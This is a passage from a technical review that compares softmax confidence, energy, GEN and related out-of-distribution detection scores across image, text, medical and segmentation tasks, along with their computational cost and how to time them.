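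*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the largest controlled study. It tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The networks were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in their training recipes. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with network accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original recipe, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further.

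The decline was steep for some detectors and absent for others. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of network or detector alone. Without the near inputs, on which every detector struggles, the figure rose to 33%. Because the networks shared an architecture and training images, this is strong evidence that the training recipe can change which detector works best.

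Krumpl and colleagues also found that Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2, PyTorch's newer combination of several training techniques, narrowed the distribution of max logits and made familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Performance dropped more for detectors that use the network's outputs than for those that use distances or statistics of its features. But softmax confidence and energy both use the outputs, so the narrowing alone doesn't explain why softmax confidence would overtake energy. The example with 1,000 classes offers one reason. A study could test it by training the same network with and without each technique and comparing both scores.

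The two transformers in Gursoy and Mansard's tests are consistent with this account. Their accuracies match PyTorch's standard ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and PyTorch's published training recipes for both include label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. The original ResNet-50 recipe uses none of these.

#### Class offsets and logit normalisation

Persistent offsets that make some classes' logits higher than others', whatever the image, are unlikely to be the main cause of energy's nine-point deficit on ViT-B/16. When Gursoy and Mansard removed these offsets, energy's average AUROC over the four networks fell by half a point. If the offsets were the main cause, removing them would have had to help ViT-B/16 greatly and harm the other networks by about as much in total.

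Logit normalisation divides each image's logits by the length of its logit vector before computing the score, so that only their relative values matter. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* recommends it for finding misclassified images after label smoothing. For detecting unfamiliar images, however, the length is often useful evidence. Normalising would help on networks where the length is misleading, but hurt on those where unfamiliar images produce smaller logits.

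### Zero-shot CLIP classifiers

A CLIP model can classify images without any training on the chosen classes. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a short text such as "a photo of a cat". The cosine similarity between the two lists, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well the text fits the image. An engineer builds a classifier by writing one text per class, and the classifier picks the class whose text has the highest similarity to the image. The logits are these similarities multiplied by a constant, about 100 in OpenAI's original CLIP.

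The constant matters a great deal for energy, as two invented images with typical similarities show.

| Image | Top similarity | Each of the other 999 | Negative energy, no scaling | Negative energy, scaled by 100 | Softmax, no scaling | Softmax, scaled by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.30 | 0.15 | 7.058 | 30.0 | 0.00116 | 0.9997 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.22 | 0.16 | 7.068 | 23.2 | 0.00106 | 0.29 |

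Without scaling, all the exponentials are close to 1, so energy mostly measures the average similarity and ranks the images wrongly. Scaling by 100 corrects the order. Softmax confidence ranks them correctly with or without scaling, even though its unscaled values look almost identical.

A second advantage of softmax confidence here is that it does not change when an image's similarity to every text rises by the same amount. A small rise like this might occur, perhaps because the image fits the words "a photo of" unusually well. If all the unfamiliar image's similarities rose by 0.09, its scaled negative energy would rise by 9, to 32.2, and exceed the familiar image's.

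In CLIP, however, the overall level of the similarities does carry information. Training compares each image with many texts and each text with many images. The second comparison penalises an image for being too similar to texts that don't describe it, which ordinary cross-entropy cannot do. This may be why the largest similarity alone works about as well as softmax confidence.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared softmax confidence with the largest similarity on NINCO. On a large CLIP model, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 81.1% and the largest similarity had 79.7%. On a smaller one, the figures were 74.9% and 74.0%. The comparison is only indirect evidence about energy, because the largest similarity ranks images exactly as the max logit does. The max logit and energy usually rank images similarly when the logit scale is large.

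The softmax also makes it easy to add a "none of these" option. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers with extra texts such as "an unrelated object". The score is the exponential of the best similarity to a real class, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the texts, so an image that fits an extra text gets a lower score. Adding those texts to the energy sum would instead make the image look more familiar, so an engineer using energy would have to leave them out or subtract their contribution.

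Lee and colleagues found that CLIP-style detection changed little when they added noise to the images but was very sensitive to how they phrased the texts. They also concluded that it generally beats methods that use images alone. But on NINCO, the better zero-shot model accepted 67.1% of unfamiliar images, while softmax confidence on the pretrained ConvNeXt-B accepted 47.2%.

### GEN, a score that uses more of the probabilities

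If the level of the logits is unreliable, an engineer can discard it and still use more than the top probability. Xixi Liu, Lochman and Zach proposed such a score in 2023, called GEN for generalised entropy. It sorts the softmax probabilities, keeps the M largest and computes:

GEN(x) = −Σ p_i^γ (1 − p_i)^γ

The usual settings for ImageNet are M = 100 and γ = 0.1. Each term is zero when a probability is 0 or 1 and larger in between. The GEN score is the negative of the sum of these terms, so a higher score means a more decisive prediction.

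The small exponent makes the score sensitive to tiny probabilities. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.87 to the sum, and one of 0.0001, five thousand times smaller, still contributes 0.40. Suppose two images have a softmax confidence of 0.90. In the first, one other class has nearly all the remaining probability, and the other 98 have about one in a million each. In the second, the remaining probability is split equally among 99 classes. Their GEN scores are about −26 and −50, respectively. The first image could be a dog that resembles two breeds, while the second slightly resembles many classes, which is more typical of an unfamiliar image.

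The table gives average AUROCs calculated from Gursoy and Mansard's results.

| Network | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax confidence | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Near | 76.0% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Far | 85.2% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| RegNet | Near | 82.6% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| RegNet | Far | 91.7% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Near | 73.5% | 62.4% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Far | 86.0% | 79.0% | 91.3% |
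| Swin-T | Near | 76.8% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| Swin-T | Far | 86.3% | 81.3% | 91.0% |

GEN has the highest average in all eight rows. On the convolutional networks, it leads energy by about one point or less, and energy is better on some individual sets, such as textures with ResNet-50. On the transformers, GEN beats softmax confidence by 2 to 5 points and energy by 6 to 14.

GEN depends only on the probabilities, yet it performs at least as well as energy even on the two networks where energy beats softmax confidence. Much of energy's advantage there may therefore come from using more classes, with the overall level of the logits adding little.

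Oh and colleagues also found that GEN beat softmax confidence on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, but their ViT-B/16 results almost certainly come from rerunning the same network. They define FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar images accepted, which is probably a mistake, because their figures nearly match those that Gursoy and Mansard calculated the other way round. Krumpl and colleagues provide more independent support for GEN. They found that its performance barely fell as newer training recipes raised accuracy above the original ResNet-50's.

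### Testing a particular network

The training recipe gives a first indication. Label smoothing, mixup or CutMix in the final stage of training is a reason to doubt energy, and pretraining on ImageNet-21K is a reason to try it. Neither is reliable enough to replace a test, which needs only one pass of each image through the network:

1. Collect about 500 familiar images that the network did not train on, and about 500 unfamiliar ones of the kinds it is likely to meet. Look through the unfamiliar images and remove any that show one of the network's classes.
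2. Save the logits for every image, and compute softmax confidence, the max logit, energy and GEN from them.
3. For each score, calculate the AUROC. Then set a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images and count how many unfamiliar ones pass.
4. Choose a score, and check it on a second set of images from different sources.

With 500 images in each group and an AUROC near 85%, the standard error is about 1.2 points. A test of this size would easily reveal a nine-point deficit like energy's on ViT-B/16, but it can't reliably separate scores that differ by half a point.

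If the max logit clearly beats energy, the lower-ranked classes are adding noise, and a lower temperature may help. If softmax confidence also beats the max logit, the overall level of the logits is hurting detection on this network, and GEN is the natural alternative.

An engineer with no suitable unfamiliar images can at least try artificial ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend simple patterns, including plain black, white and grey frames like those a faulty camera might produce, and count a detector as failing if it accepts more than 10% of any one kind. A failure is enough to rule a score out, although a pass is little evidence that the score will work on realistic photographs. The engineer needs to repeat the whole test whenever the developers retrain the network, even if the architecture and classes stay the same.

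## Does the better score change with the kind of failure and the kind of data?

Softmax confidence is usually better than energy at catching familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For unfamiliar inputs, neither score is better on every kind of data, and on some specialised images both are close to chance. A system that must catch both kinds of failure can use the two scores together, although most of the evidence for this comes from combining softmax confidence with something other than plain energy.

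### Catching mistakes is a different task

If a system acts on the answers of a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, it should reject the answer for a fox and the answer for a dog misclassified as a cat, because both are wrong. Selective classification is the task of deciding which answers to reject.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) divides inputs into three groups: correctly classified familiar inputs, misclassified familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs. An out-of-distribution detector should accept the misclassified inputs along with the correctly classified ones, but a selective classifier should reject them along with the unfamiliar ones. Scoring misclassified inputs more like correctly classified ones can therefore improve out-of-distribution detection while making selective classification worse.

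Energy detected unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence did on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist as the unfamiliar set. But it was no better at separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones. The gain came from giving misclassified images higher scores. Softmax confidence raised more false alarms, mostly on images that the classifier had got wrong.

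The ambiguity term r explains why. Many mistakes happen when two classes have similar logits, which makes r larger. A larger r lowers softmax confidence but adds to negative energy. Suppose a model classifies one photograph of a dog correctly, with a logit of 10 for "dog", and misclassifies another, with logits of 9.5 for "cat" and 9.4 for "dog". If all the other logits are far lower, softmax confidence is almost 100% for the first photograph and 52% for the second, while negative energy is 10.0 for the first and 10.1 for the second.

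A near-tie between two classes adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the energy score, so energy can still catch a mistake if the top logit is clearly lower than usual, which seems to happen often. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit more than one class with unfamiliar images. Detectors based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%, so many of the ambiguous familiar photographs must have had low scores.

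*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposes scores based on margins between raw logits, and reports that they reject mistakes and unfamiliar inputs more reliably than softmax scores do, so using raw logits isn't a problem in itself. A margin measures how far the top class is ahead of the others, so it gives near-ties a low score, as softmax confidence does but energy doesn't.

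Which score leaves fewer wrong answers also depends on how many unfamiliar inputs arrive. Suppose softmax confidence lets through 20% of mistakes on familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar inputs, while energy lets through 50% of those mistakes and 30% of unfamiliar inputs. Energy then leaves fewer wrong answers only if there are more than three times as many unfamiliar inputs as mistakes on familiar ones.

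| Inputs received | Failures accepted, softmax confidence | Failures accepted, energy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 mistakes, 100 unfamiliar | 58 | 75 |
| 50 mistakes, 500 unfamiliar | 210 | 175 |

One of the two failures may also do more harm than the other. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) lets the user set the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar input. However, the user usually doesn't know how common unfamiliar inputs will be.

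### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. A stricter threshold reduces coverage and, if the score is useful, also reduces selective risk. Two metrics average errors over all levels of coverage, and lower is better for both. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages selective risk. AUGRC, the generalised version, averages the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong.

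The table shows five images, three that the classifier gets right and two that it gets wrong, in three different orders.

| Order, from highest score to lowest | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 0.50 | 0.24 |

In the last row, a system that accepts only the top image has a selective risk of 100%, so one high-scoring mistake greatly affects AURC. AUGRC counts that mistake as one image in five at every level of coverage.

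Even the perfect order in the first row doesn't reach zero, because the classifier still gets two images wrong. Both measures therefore depend on the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of the score, so they are most useful for comparing scores on the same network.

### Which scores lead for each kind of failure

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) used both measures to compare about twenty scores. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. Their familiar data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far by how closely the images resembled the training data in CLIP's features.

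They tested the detection of mistakes separately and compared unfamiliar inputs only with familiar ones that had been classified correctly. Energy's high scores for mistakes, which produced its gain in Xia and Bouganis's experiment, therefore could not improve its result.

For each test, they ranked the scores and looked for the group that was statistically indistinguishable from the best. These are the scores they highlight:

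| What the score must catch | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar inputs | Softmax confidence, GEN | Softmax confidence, GEN and two other entropy scores |
| Near unfamiliar inputs | Energy, max logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid and far unfamiliar inputs | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

The scores that lead for mistakes all use the softmax probabilities. Most of the other leading scores use the geometry of the features. CTM measures the angle between an input's features and the closest class weight vector, and fDBD estimates the distance to the boundaries between classes. Kernel PCA measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features reconstruct the input's features. GradNorm instead measures the size of a gradient in the last layer. NNGuide multiplies a base score, usually negative energy, by the input's similarity to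 the nearest training examples, so energy still contributes to one of the leading methods on far inputs.

Energy was in the top group for near inputs on VGG-13 but became less competitive as the inputs grew more distant and the number of classes increased. It was not among the highlighted scores for the transformer or for catching mistakes. These findings are consistent with the OpenOOD v1.5 results, where energy gained most over softmax confidence on far inputs, because energy can beat softmax confidence there while both fall behind scores based on geometry.

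Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the results to how tightly each network clusters its features by class. VGG-13 formed tight clusters on CIFAR-10, and the correct class's logit was consistently far above the others, which suits the energy and max-logit scores. The transformer's clusters were looser. But only the transformer had been pretrained, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. The rankings also don't show how large the differences were.

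### Plankton and plant disease

Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, trained networks to recognise 54 categories of plankton from Daya Bay in China. They used 26 other biological categories from the same waters as near inputs. Energy scores and softmax confidence both did best on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network.

| Measure | Softmax confidence | Energy |
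|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones pass | 35.3% | 23.6% |
| Familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Familiar images flagged when the detector catches 99% of unfamiliar ones | 44.6% | 73.1% |

As on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs are almost equal, but the better score depends on which error matters more. Han and colleagues want to keep images of the important species, so they set the threshold from familiar data, which favours energy. A survey looking for new species would need to catch almost every unfamiliar image, and softmax confidence would then raise far fewer false alarms. For far inputs such as bubbles, Han and colleagues report each score on the network that suited it best, so those results aren't a direct comparison.

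Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, found a case where neither score was useful. Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The model's balanced accuracy, which is its average accuracy over the five classes, was 93.4%.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% |
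| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% |

Shah's table shows no useful gain from energy over softmax confidence, although the paper calls energy a "meaningful improvement". On cars and flowers, both scores were near or below chance. The table gives softmax confidence an AUROC of 41.5% on flowers, but the paper elsewhere gives 58%, which is almost exactly 100% minus 41.5%. Both figures are poor, and one of them probably has the scores in reverse order.

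The network's features did contain useful information, since the distance from an image's features to those of the five nearest training images had an AUROC of 81% on flowers. The failure on cars also shows that these scores can do poorly on inputs that look very different to a person.

### Medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets for OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark published in 2025. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, detectors based on features beat those based on probabilities in most of the tests, and methods that worked on everyday photographs often failed. One explanation is that medical images vary less and have fewer classes. These results are a reason to test a feature-based detector in a clinic, but they don't establish whether softmax confidence or energy is better.

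The evidence favours softmax confidence for catching wrong answers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe a 2023 study by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger that used skin images, chest X-rays, microscope images and CT scans of lung nodules. None of the more advanced confidence scores consistently beat softmax confidence. The best average result came from softmax confidence combined with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with some units randomly switched off.

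### Text

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, compared the scores on requests to chatbots and voice assistants. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on five or ten examples of each type of request, and repeated every experiment 20 times with new examples. The table gives AUROC.

| Dataset | Classes | 5 examples, softmax | 5 examples, energy | 10 examples, softmax | 10 examples, energy |
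|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| ROSTD | 12 | 92.1% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 97.0% |
| ROSTD, merged classes | 3 | 93.0% | 93.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| SNIPS | 5 | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 89.8% |

Energy did better than softmax confidence in seven of the eight comparisons, but always by less than two points. The result is clearest on CLINC150, where the standard deviation across runs was about 0.4 points or less. With five examples per class on that dataset, energy flagged 21.9% of familiar requests when catching 95% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 25.2% for softmax confidence. Energy did worse by that measure on CIFAR-10 and plankton.

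The two versions of ROSTD use the same unfamiliar requests. Merging the classes reduced energy's lead from 1.8 points to 0.5 with five examples per class, and from 1.7 to 0.8 with ten. This is consistent with the explanation that energy helps most when familiar inputs fit several similar classes about equally well. But merging also reduced the number of training examples, which could be part of the cause.

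Li and colleagues tested BART, another language model, on a task with only three classes. The model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs, softmax confidence accepted 82.6% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, and energy accepted 88.3%. Both accepted about 95% of pairs from SNLI, which are based on image captions, so neither score separated them from familiar pairs. However, SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting its pairs may be right if the only goal is to avoid wrong answers.

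### Individual pixels

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel in an image. In *Energy-Aware NECO*, Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026) tested energy on driving scenes with 19 known classes. Energy alone had an AUROC of 81.7% for detecting pixels of unknown objects. A geometric score, which measures how much of a pixel's features lies along the main directions of the familiar data, had 82.8%. A weighted average of the two had 85.4%.

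The experiment tested the entropy of an ensemble, which measures how widely several networks' predictions are spread across the classes, but not softmax confidence. The entropy score's AUROC was 81.2%, and its maps highlighted the edges between objects. At the edge of a car, the predictions for a pixel may be split between "car" and "road", both of which are known classes. Softmax confidence would probably raise false alarms there too, while energy should be less affected because it doesn't penalise ambiguity.

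### Deliberately altered images

Small, deliberate changes to a photograph can make a classifier give the wrong answer even though the picture looks much the same to a person. Gursoy and Mansard tested both scores on ImageNet photographs altered in ten ways, counting every altered image as unfamiliar.

| Network | Average AUROC, softmax confidence | Average AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.6% | 54.6% |
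| RegNet | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| Swin-T | 60.0% | 59.4% |

Apart from energy on RegNet, the results are not far above chance. On ViT-B/16, softmax confidence loses the large lead it had with ordinary unfamiliar images. The altered photographs still show known classes, so this test is closer to catching mistakes than to detecting new kinds of object.

The alterations were designed to fool the classifier, without regard to the detector. When Gursoy and Mansard designed alterations to evade their own detector, many of the altered images also evaded softmax confidence and energy. So neither score is a dependable defence against someone trying to deceive the system.

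### Using the two scores together

The simplest combination has two thresholds, and the system accepts an input only if it passes both. The pattern of the scores also suggests what to do with a rejected input:

| Negative energy | Softmax confidence | Likely reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | One known class fits well | Accept the answer |
| High | Low | Several known classes compete | Show the top classes to a person |
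| Low | High or low | No known class fits well | Treat the input as unfamiliar |

The person reviewing the second group also needs a "none of these" option, because a fox may look partly like a cat and partly like a dog.

An engineer can set both thresholds using familiar data. If each rejects 50 of 1,000 familiar images, together they reject between 50 and 100, depending on how many images fail both. If the total is higher than 50 and the engineer can accept only 50 rejections, one or both thresholds must be loosened. If the images have labels, the engineer can also count how many of those that pass are misclassified.

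A weighted sum is another option. Adding λ times the log of softmax confidence to negative energy gives:

−E(x) + λ log MSP(x) = m(x) + (1 − λ) r(x)

With λ = 1, this is the max logit, which does not account for ambiguity. With λ = 2, it is m − r, which penalises ambiguity, but a very high max logit can outweigh the penalty for a tie. For example, two equal logits of 20 give m − r = 19.3, well above the score for a clear example with a single logit of 10. Using separate thresholds avoids this problem.

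Xia and Bouganis designed a combined score, SIRC, to keep softmax confidence's ability to catch mistakes:

SIRC(x) = −(1 − MSP(x)) · (1 + exp(−b(S(x) − a)))

Here S is a second score that is lower for unfamiliar inputs. The constant a is its average on familiar data minus three standard deviations, and b is one divided by the standard deviation. When S is at its average, the exponential is only 0.05, so softmax confidence largely determines the ranking. When S is six standard deviations below average, the second bracket is about 21, and an image with 99% confidence ranks the same as one with 80% confidence and an average S.

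Across a range of convolutional networks and unfamiliar datasets, SIRC matched or beat softmax confidence at catching both kinds of failure. Xia and Bouganis used two measures of the features, not energy, as the second score, S. They wanted an S that doesn't separate correct answers from mistakes. Energy may not meet this condition, since mistakes can change both m and r. An engineer can check whether it does on labelled familiar data before using energy as S.

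The closest test of two thresholds is in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026). It pairs softmax confidence with ReAct, which caps unusually large features and then normally computes the energy score. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the pair had a higher F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, than either score alone. The pair could not have had a lower F1 on the data used to choose the thresholds, because setting one threshold low enough turns it off. The better evidence comes from new data, where handwritten digits replaced CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images and the pair still had a higher F1 with the same thresholds.

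*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests a similar arrangement on recordings of brain activity. A separate detector, SITN, rejected unfamiliar recordings, and softmax confidence rejected uncertain answers. On familiar recordings, adding softmax confidence to SITN raised accuracy from 80.8% to 84.1% but lowered coverage from 98.5% to 86.9%. When the test also included recordings altered by resampling, accuracy was 80.7% with SITN alone and 84.1% with both.

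Combining scores doesn't always help. Li and colleagues added softmax confidence to a feature-distance score after putting both on a common scale. For some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or on a set of objects from outside ImageNet's classes. If an unfamiliar input has nearly the same features as a familiar one, both scores and their sum miss it.

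## What does each score add in time and memory per input?

Softmax confidence and the energy score each add about four arithmetic operations per class once a classifier has produced its logits. For an ordinary image classifier, this is at most a few millionths of the computation needed to process the image, so speed is rarely a reason to prefer one score to the other. The exceptions involve very large numbers of classes, chips that compute exponentials slowly, and low-precision arithmetic.

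### Operations per input

Both scores start with the numerically stable calculation that subtracts the max logit before exponentiating. The table counts the operations for K classes.

| Step | Max logit | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest logit | K − 1 comparisons | K − 1 comparisons | K − 1 comparisons |
| Subtract it from each logit | none | K subtractions | K subtractions |
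| Exponentiate the differences | none | K exponentials | K exponentials |
| Add the results | none | K − 1 additions | K − 1 additions |
| Finish | none | 1 division | 1 logarithm, 1 addition |
| Total for K = 1,000 | 999 | 3,999 | 4,000 |

The max logit adds almost no time or memory, because the classifier has to find the largest logit anyway to choose a class. If the system already computes softmax probabilities, energy adds only one logarithm and one addition.

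ResNet-50 performs about four billion multiplications and as many additions to process one image. Even if each exponential counts as twenty simple operations, the energy score adds only about 23,000 operations, or three millionths of the total. By contrast, ODIN's change to the input image requires a second forward pass and a backward pass. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this makes inference at least three times slower.

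More classes don't change the comparison much, because the last layer grows with them. In ResNet-50, that layer does 2,048 multiplications per class, one for each feature, or about two million for 1,000 classes. The scores add about four operations per class.

### Memory

The energy and softmax detectors each store one threshold, a 32-bit number that takes four bytes. Separate thresholds for 1,000 predicted classes, as Guarrera and colleagues proposed, would take 4 KB. By comparison, ResNet-50's 25 million weights take about 100 MB, and the nearest-neighbour detector that Gursoy and Mansard tested needs gigabytes to store its ImageNet features.

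Logs can take more space than the detector. Saving all 1,000 logits for a million images takes 4 GB, but saving only the max logit m and the ambiguity term r takes 8 MB. An engineer can later use those two numbers to compare softmax confidence, the max logit and energy, or to change a threshold, without running the network again.

### Measured times

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, timed both scores on batches of images. The table gives the total time as a multiple of one forward pass.

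| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BiT-S-101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

One logarithm and one addition per image can't account for 4% of the time a vision transformer takes. Dadalto and colleagues call the test a "naive benchmark" and expect that more efficient implementations exist.

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, measured time per image on a Tesla T4 GPU. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, each score took 0.53 milliseconds, including the forward pass. With a DenseNet, softmax confidence took 0.87 milliseconds and energy took 0.90.

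Liu and Qin's ImageNet comparison lists softmax confidence and energy at 7.04 milliseconds each, and their own detector, fDBD, at 6.81. But they measured only fDBD themselves and copied the other two times from an earlier paper, so the 0.23-millisecond difference may have nothing to do with the scores.

The gaps are larger in the timings that Gursoy and Mansard made on an H100, a much faster GPU. These are the total times for a whole CIFAR-10 benchmark:

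| Score | Total time |
|---|---|
| Max logit | 19.2 s |
| Softmax confidence | 25.6 s |
| Energy | 26.9 s |
| GEN | 84.8 s |

Softmax confidence took a third longer than the max logit, although with ten classes it needs only about thirty more operations per image. For a million images, that would add about thirty million operations, and an H100 can do tens of trillions per second. The same benchmark includes DICE, which drops some of the last layer's weights and then computes the energy score. DICE took 23.5 seconds, including 4.3 seconds of setup, which was less than the energy score took without the extra work.

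Gursoy and Mansard attribute GEN's long time to overhead in the code and advise reading the table's times as those of particular implementations. The same caution applies to the smaller gaps, since a program might compute all the exponentials twice by calling one function for the softmax, to choose the class, and another for the energy. Loading images from disk can also take longer in one run than in the next.

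### How to time a score

A GPU works through a queue of operations. The program adds each operation to the queue and usually carries on without waiting for the result, so a careless timer may measure only how long the program took to fill the queue. To compare two scores fairly:

1. Put the same logits on the GPU for both scores and time each score alone. Then time the whole path from image to decision.
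2. Run about fifty batches without recording them, because the first few include one-off work such as loading code and reserving memory.
3. Synchronise, which means waiting for the GPU to finish, just before starting the timer and again just before stopping it.
4. Repeat the measurement several hundred times, alternating between the scores, and report the median and the slowest 1%.
5. Do all this with one image at a time and with the batch size that the real system will use.

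Starting a GPU operation takes roughly the same time for any batch size, so the startup time is a smaller share of the total for larger batches. Suppose a score consists of five small operations that each take 10 microseconds to start. If a robot processes one camera frame at a time and each forward pass takes 5 milliseconds, the five starts add 1%. If a service sorts stored photographs overnight in batches of 256 and each forward pass takes 200 milliseconds, they add only 0.025%.

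If the overhead matters, a programmer can combine the steps into a single GPU operation, which will usually save more time than replacing energy with softmax confidence.

### Very large numbers of classes

A language model computes one logit for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Reading that many logits from memory can take longer than doing the arithmetic on them.

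Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, count the memory accesses. The standard stable method goes through the logits three times, to find the maximum, to add up the exponentials and to write out the probabilities. That makes three reads and one write per logit. Their method finds the maximum and the sum in one pass, by keeping a running maximum m and a running sum d. For each new logit f, it makes these updates:

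m_new = max(m, f)

d_new = d · exp(m − m_new) + exp(f − m_new)

The first term rescales the old sum whenever a new maximum appears. Suppose the logits of the cat photograph arrive in the order 2, 6, 1. After the first logit, m is 2 and d is 1. The second logit raises m to 6, and d becomes exp(−4) + 1, or 1.018. The third leaves m at 6 and adds exp(−5) to d, which becomes 1.025. Softmax confidence is 1/d, or 97.6%, and negative energy is m + log d, or 6.02.

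A detector can compute either score in one pass over the logits, and the same pass can record which class had the largest logit. It can skip the final softmax pass, which computes every class's probability, because neither score uses the individual probabilities of classes other than the top one.

On a Tesla V100 GPU, the one-pass method made no difference to the speed of a full softmax up to about 1,000 classes. At 4,000 classes it was about 1.3 times as fast for batches of 4,000 inputs, and 1.15 times as fast for batches of 10, which are too small to use the GPU fully. When the program needed only the five largest probabilities, combining the search for them with the softmax reduced memory accesses per logit from five to one and was almost five times as fast at 25,000 classes. A detector that needs only the top class resembles this case. These speed-ups apply only to the softmax step, not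 to the whole network.

Memory speed is also the bottleneck on ordinary processors. Dukhan and Ablavatski (2020), in *The Two-Pass Softmax Algorithm*, found that it limited all three passes of a well-optimised softmax program. Their two-pass version was up to 28% faster when the logits didn't fit in the processor's cache, its small store of fast memory. A thousand logits take only 4 KB, so they fit easily.

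Computing the logits takes more work than computing the score from them. With 250,000 classes and 2,048 features, the last layer's weights take 2 GB in 32-bit form, while the logits for one input take 1 MB. The score's share of memory traffic rises with batch size because the GPU can reuse the weights across inputs, but each input has its own logits.

Some models are so large that their developers divide the classes among several GPUs. Milakov and Gimelshein show that partial results can be merged in any order, so each GPU has to send only its own m and d for each input instead of its full list of logits.

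### Chips without fast exponentials

Exponentials are harder to compute on some special-purpose chips. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021) explains that the softmax is difficult for Google's TPU-v3 AI chip and similar designs. Exponentials take a lot of hardware to compute, typically with a table of stored values and a correction formula, and the three passes usually go to the chip's slower external memory. Liu and Qin add that both logarithms and exponentials often need large tables on small devices, which take time and storage. The max logit needs no logarithms or exponentials, and on many networks it detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as energy.

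The smallest devices may use no floating-point numbers. Engineers prepare a network for them by quantisation, which replaces 32-bit numbers with shorter ones, often 8-bit integers. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) tests image classifiers on two small processors. Its conversion software stops if any operation would have to stay in floating point, and the model's inputs and outputs are also 8-bit integers.

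An 8-bit output represents a real number through a scale and a zero point:

integer = real value / scale + zero point

The largest integer output still identifies the top class, but computing a score may require converting the integers back to real values. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) describes this conversion on Google's Edge TPU, though its detector uses a variational autoencoder rather than a classifier.

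For the max logit, an engineer can convert the threshold once instead. If the scale is 0.125, the zero point is −32 and the threshold is 7.3, the converted threshold is 7.3 / 0.125 − 32 = 26.4, so the device flags an image when its largest output is 26 or less.

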